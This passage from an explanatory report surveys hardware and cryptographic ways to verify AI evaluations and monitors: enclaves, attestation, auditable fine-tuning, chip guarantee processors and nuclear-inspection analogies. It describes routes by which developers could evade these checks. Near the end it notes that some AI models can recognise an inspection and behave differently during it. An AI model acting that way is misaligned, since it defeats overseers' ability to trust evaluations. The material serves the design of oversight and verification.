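A trusted execution environment also keeps both the weights and the test secret, and it runs at much closer to normal speed. The processor sets aside a protected area, often called an enclave, and encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the assessor sends in the encrypted test. The chip decrypts both inside the enclave, runs the test and releases the score.

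Both sides need to know what code is running before they send anything. The chip tells them through hardware attestation, a message it signs with a secret key that the manufacturer put there. The message contains a hash of the code. The recipient checks three things:

- The signature comes from a genuine chip.
- The hash matches code that the recipient has examined.
- The message includes a random number the recipient has just sent, so it isn't a recording of an old one.

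Bicakci stresses that hardware attestation can show that the right model processed the right input, but not that the model's decision was a good one. If the assessor wrote a poor test, the enclave would run it correctly and still produce a meaningless score.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for almost exactly this task. Their design involves a developer with a secret model, an assessor with a secret test, a regulator who approves the test, and users who want to know whether they are talking to a tested model. None of them has to trust the company that runs the computers. The test works like this:

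1. The assessor and the regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. An enclave starts from publicly available code, creates an encryption key and issues a hardware attestation that covers both.
3. The developer and the assessor check this message, encrypt their material with the key and send it in.
4. The enclave runs the test in a further isolated area, so that malicious code in the test or the model can't interfere with the result.
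5. The enclave releases a single overall score, with a hardware attestation that ties it to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Anyone can look these up in a public log.

Later, a user can send a question to an enclave that runs the same model. The enclave returns an answer and a signed message linking that answer to the model's hash and test score.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. They compared it with the same model on an ordinary graphics chip:

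| | Enclave | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Score on general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the graphics chip. The paper's main figure is 21.7 times, but according to the prices in its results, this compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor that has no enclave. Most of the slowdown also came from using an ordinary processor, since the same number of cores produced only 2.04 tokens per second without an enclave. A test of 200,000 tokens would take 30 hours in the enclave instead of 16 minutes on the graphics chip, but would still cost only about $12. Schnabl and colleagues think the overhead could fall to about five times with graphics chips that support enclaves.

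The lower accuracy matters more for verification. To fit the model into the enclave, the researchers compressed its weights to 4-bit numbers, which made it slightly less accurate. If the threshold on the knowledge test had been 55%, the original would have passed and the compressed copy would have failed. On a test for dangerous skills, where a low score is reassuring, the same loss of accuracy could make a developer's model look safer than it is. The enclave can prove that a compressed copy came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike.

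Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Very large models don't fit on one chip, and the enclaves available to the researchers couldn't span several. Users might extract information about the model through cleverly chosen prompts. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker. Running the same test on two makers' chips would make a false score harder to produce, but a flaw in either chip could expose the weights and the questions. The 2026 trial by Trask and colleagues with a proprietary Google model suggests that some of the size limits are already easing.

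### Auditable fine-tuning and inference

A test score doesn't show how the developer trained the monitor. The developer might claim that it used an agreed set of examples and left out certain others. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system designed for a similar problem. A customer pays a cloud company to fine-tune a secret model, supplies the training data and settings, and wants to know whether the company used them. An assessor could take the customer's place.

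1. The company publishes a hash of the starting model.
2. AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps.
3. The company trains the model on its usual chips, stores the values that enter and leave each block, and sends the customer their hashes.
4. After training, the customer picks some blocks at random.
5. An enclave repeats the calculations in those blocks. It checks that the stored values match the hashes and that its own results agree with them, apart from small rounding differences.

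This resembles re-running training segments, but AFTUNE also divides the run by layer, so the enclave never has to hold the whole model. With the largest blocks tested, AFTUNE added 11% to the training time of a 14-billion-parameter model and 18% to that of an 8-billion-parameter model. Training even a much smaller image model entirely inside an enclave took 31 times as long as normal.

Storage is a bigger problem. The 14-billion-parameter model produced 179 gigabytes of records for 2,048 training examples, so a million examples would need about 87 terabytes. The company can save fewer records and recalculate the rest when the customer asks, but the recalculated records have to match the originals exactly, which some chips and operations don't allow.

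If the customer checks 10 of 1,000 blocks at random, it has about a 65% chance of catching a company that tampered with 100 of them, but only a 1% chance if the company tampered with one. Jin and colleagues suggest choosing blocks based on the suspected fraud. For instance, to find out whether someone added harmful training data, the customer can check the first block of layers at every training step, where the data enters. The customer should also wait until training is over to check, because a company that sees which blocks get checked can learn where to cheat.

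AFTUNE can check individual answers from the finished model in the same way, but this part is less ready. With the 16-bit numbers common in AI, rounding differences were large enough for a cheating company to hide changes in them. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the differences by a factor of at least 1,000, but would make most developers' models run more slowly. Jin and colleagues also assume that nobody can break into the enclave.

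### Guarantees built into AI chips

Enclaves protect one job at a time, but checking a claim about everything a company's chips did requires a mechanism on every chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, smaller processor. This "guarantee processor" can read all data and instructions that enter or leave the AI chip, and can sign statements about them. If anyone tries to open the case, the processor erases its signing keys. The design would be open source so that rival countries could inspect it.

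The signed statements would work much like receipts. Guarantee processors could combine them and publish only a general result, such as that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train. Petrie and colleagues think they could even support a claim that no model above some limit was ever trained on a particular set of chips. One way to do this would be:

1. After each job, the guarantee processor issues a receipt with the number of operations and hashes of the weights before and after.
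2. It numbers the receipts in order and also issues them for idle time, so a missing one leaves a visible gap.
3. A program links two receipts when the final weights of one job are the starting weights of the next, and adds up the operations along each chain.
4. The program publishes only whether any chain exceeded the limit.

With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a developer might try to split a larger run into three jobs of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each. Each receipt would show a job under the limit, but the chain of receipts would add up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. To break the chain, the developer could export the weights, change them slightly and reload them as a new model, so the program would have to treat any trained weights without a history as suspicious.

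A receipt can show that something didn't happen on the chip that issued it, but not on other chips, so inspectors would still need an inventory to rule out undeclared chips. Chips already in use also lack the tamper-proof case. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible but expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Such hardware is probably necessary for AAL-4, the highest assurance level.

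The same processors could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that lacks a licence. This would give whoever sets the rules control over other people's computers, which many owners would resist more than verification alone.

### What nuclear inspectors learned to do

Arms control inspectors have long faced a similar problem. If a treaty requires a country to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors need to confirm that the object in a container is a real warhead without learning its design. One solution is an information barrier, a closed box containing a radiation detector and a computer. The box measures radiation from the container, compares the result with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment between 1996 and 2002.

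The box has the same weakness as an enclave. Inspectors have to trust that it really measures the object, the host country has to trust that it stores nothing, and each side has reason to suspect a box the other built.

In 2014, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a zero-knowledge protocol that never records the secret measurement. Inspectors compare each object with a reference warhead they trust, such as one taken from a missile they picked at random. They send neutrons through the object and count how many reach each detector behind it. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, which is a fixed total, say 1,000, minus the number of neutrons that a real warhead would let through to that detector. The host loads 400 where 600 neutrons would get through, and 750 where 250 would. A real warhead then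 gives about 1,000 at every detector, which reveals nothing about its shape, while a different object gives uneven totals.

The host could try to pass off a fake by loading the detectors with counts that match the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use for the reference and which for the object. A fake would need different counts from the reference, so it has at most a one-in-two chance of passing each round and about a one-in-1,000 chance of passing ten. In 2016, researchers demonstrated the idea with arrangements of metal cubes.

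The precedent shows that rivals can design a check that reveals almost nothing, but AI verification differs in several ways. The inspectors only check whether an object matches a reference. Comparing hashes does this almost perfectly for AI models, but checking whether a model is safe is harder because nobody has a reference model that defines "safe".

Warheads are also physical objects that inspectors can tag and watch until workers take them apart. A developer can copy a model's weights in minutes, so inspectors can't infer from one copy what happened to the others. Unlike warheads, some AI models can also recognise an inspection and behave differently during it.

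### From the tested model to the one in use

Each of these tools ties a result to particular data. If the monitor passes, the public learns that a model with a certain hash scored at least 95%. The developer could still monitor its agents with a cheaper model. Song lists many such shortcuts for models that serve customers, including using smaller models, using less precise numbers and cutting off long inputs. Song notes that users can rarely detect these shortcuts from the answers.

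Zero-knowledge proofs create a further gap because they usually cover a whole-number copy of the model, which is much faster to prove but can behave differently from the original. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving the main multiplications for one token in one layer of a 14-billion-parameter model would take an estimated 34 hours in the usual floating-point numbers, compared with 95 seconds in whole numbers. In Solberg's main test, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's only 86% of the time. For two other models, the copies' scores on common tests stayed within about two percentage points of the originals' scores. A difference of that size could move a monitor that scores 95.5% below a 95% threshold, but not one that scores 99%.

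The simplest remedy is for the developer to use the whole-number copy in practice. Song instead proposes leaving the original model unchanged and proving random samples of its calculations, allowing for rounding. At the default settings, though, a developer could get nearly half of the computation wrong and still pass. Stricter settings require more samples, which takes more computation. So far Song has tested the main proof only on small models. The proof for one with 0.6 billion parameters took about seven and a half minutes.

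The developer could run the monitor in an enclave that signs each verdict together with the hash of the monitor's weights. The assessor would compare the signed verdicts with the log of agent actions to see whether the tested monitor had read every action. The hash should also cover the monitor's instructions and the threshold at which it raises an alert, since changing either could make a good model useless.

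Secure hardware's guarantees depend on the chip's manufacturer keeping its signing keys safe and designing the enclave well, and researchers have defeated hardware attestation with physical attacks. The risk of such attacks is greatest when the developer keeps the chips in its own building. An assessor who suspects deliberate fraud should want the machines in a place that neither side controls alone.

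Many safety practices can't be checked inside an enclave because they consist of what people do. A signed log can show that an employee clicked "approve" 40 seconds after an alert, but not whether they understood it. A safety team may have the formal power to stop a release but know that its managers would never accept that decision. The developer could commit to the minutes of the meeting that approved the monitor, which would prove that nobody had changed them since. But an assessor would have to ask the people who were there whether anyone raised doubts that the minutes left out.
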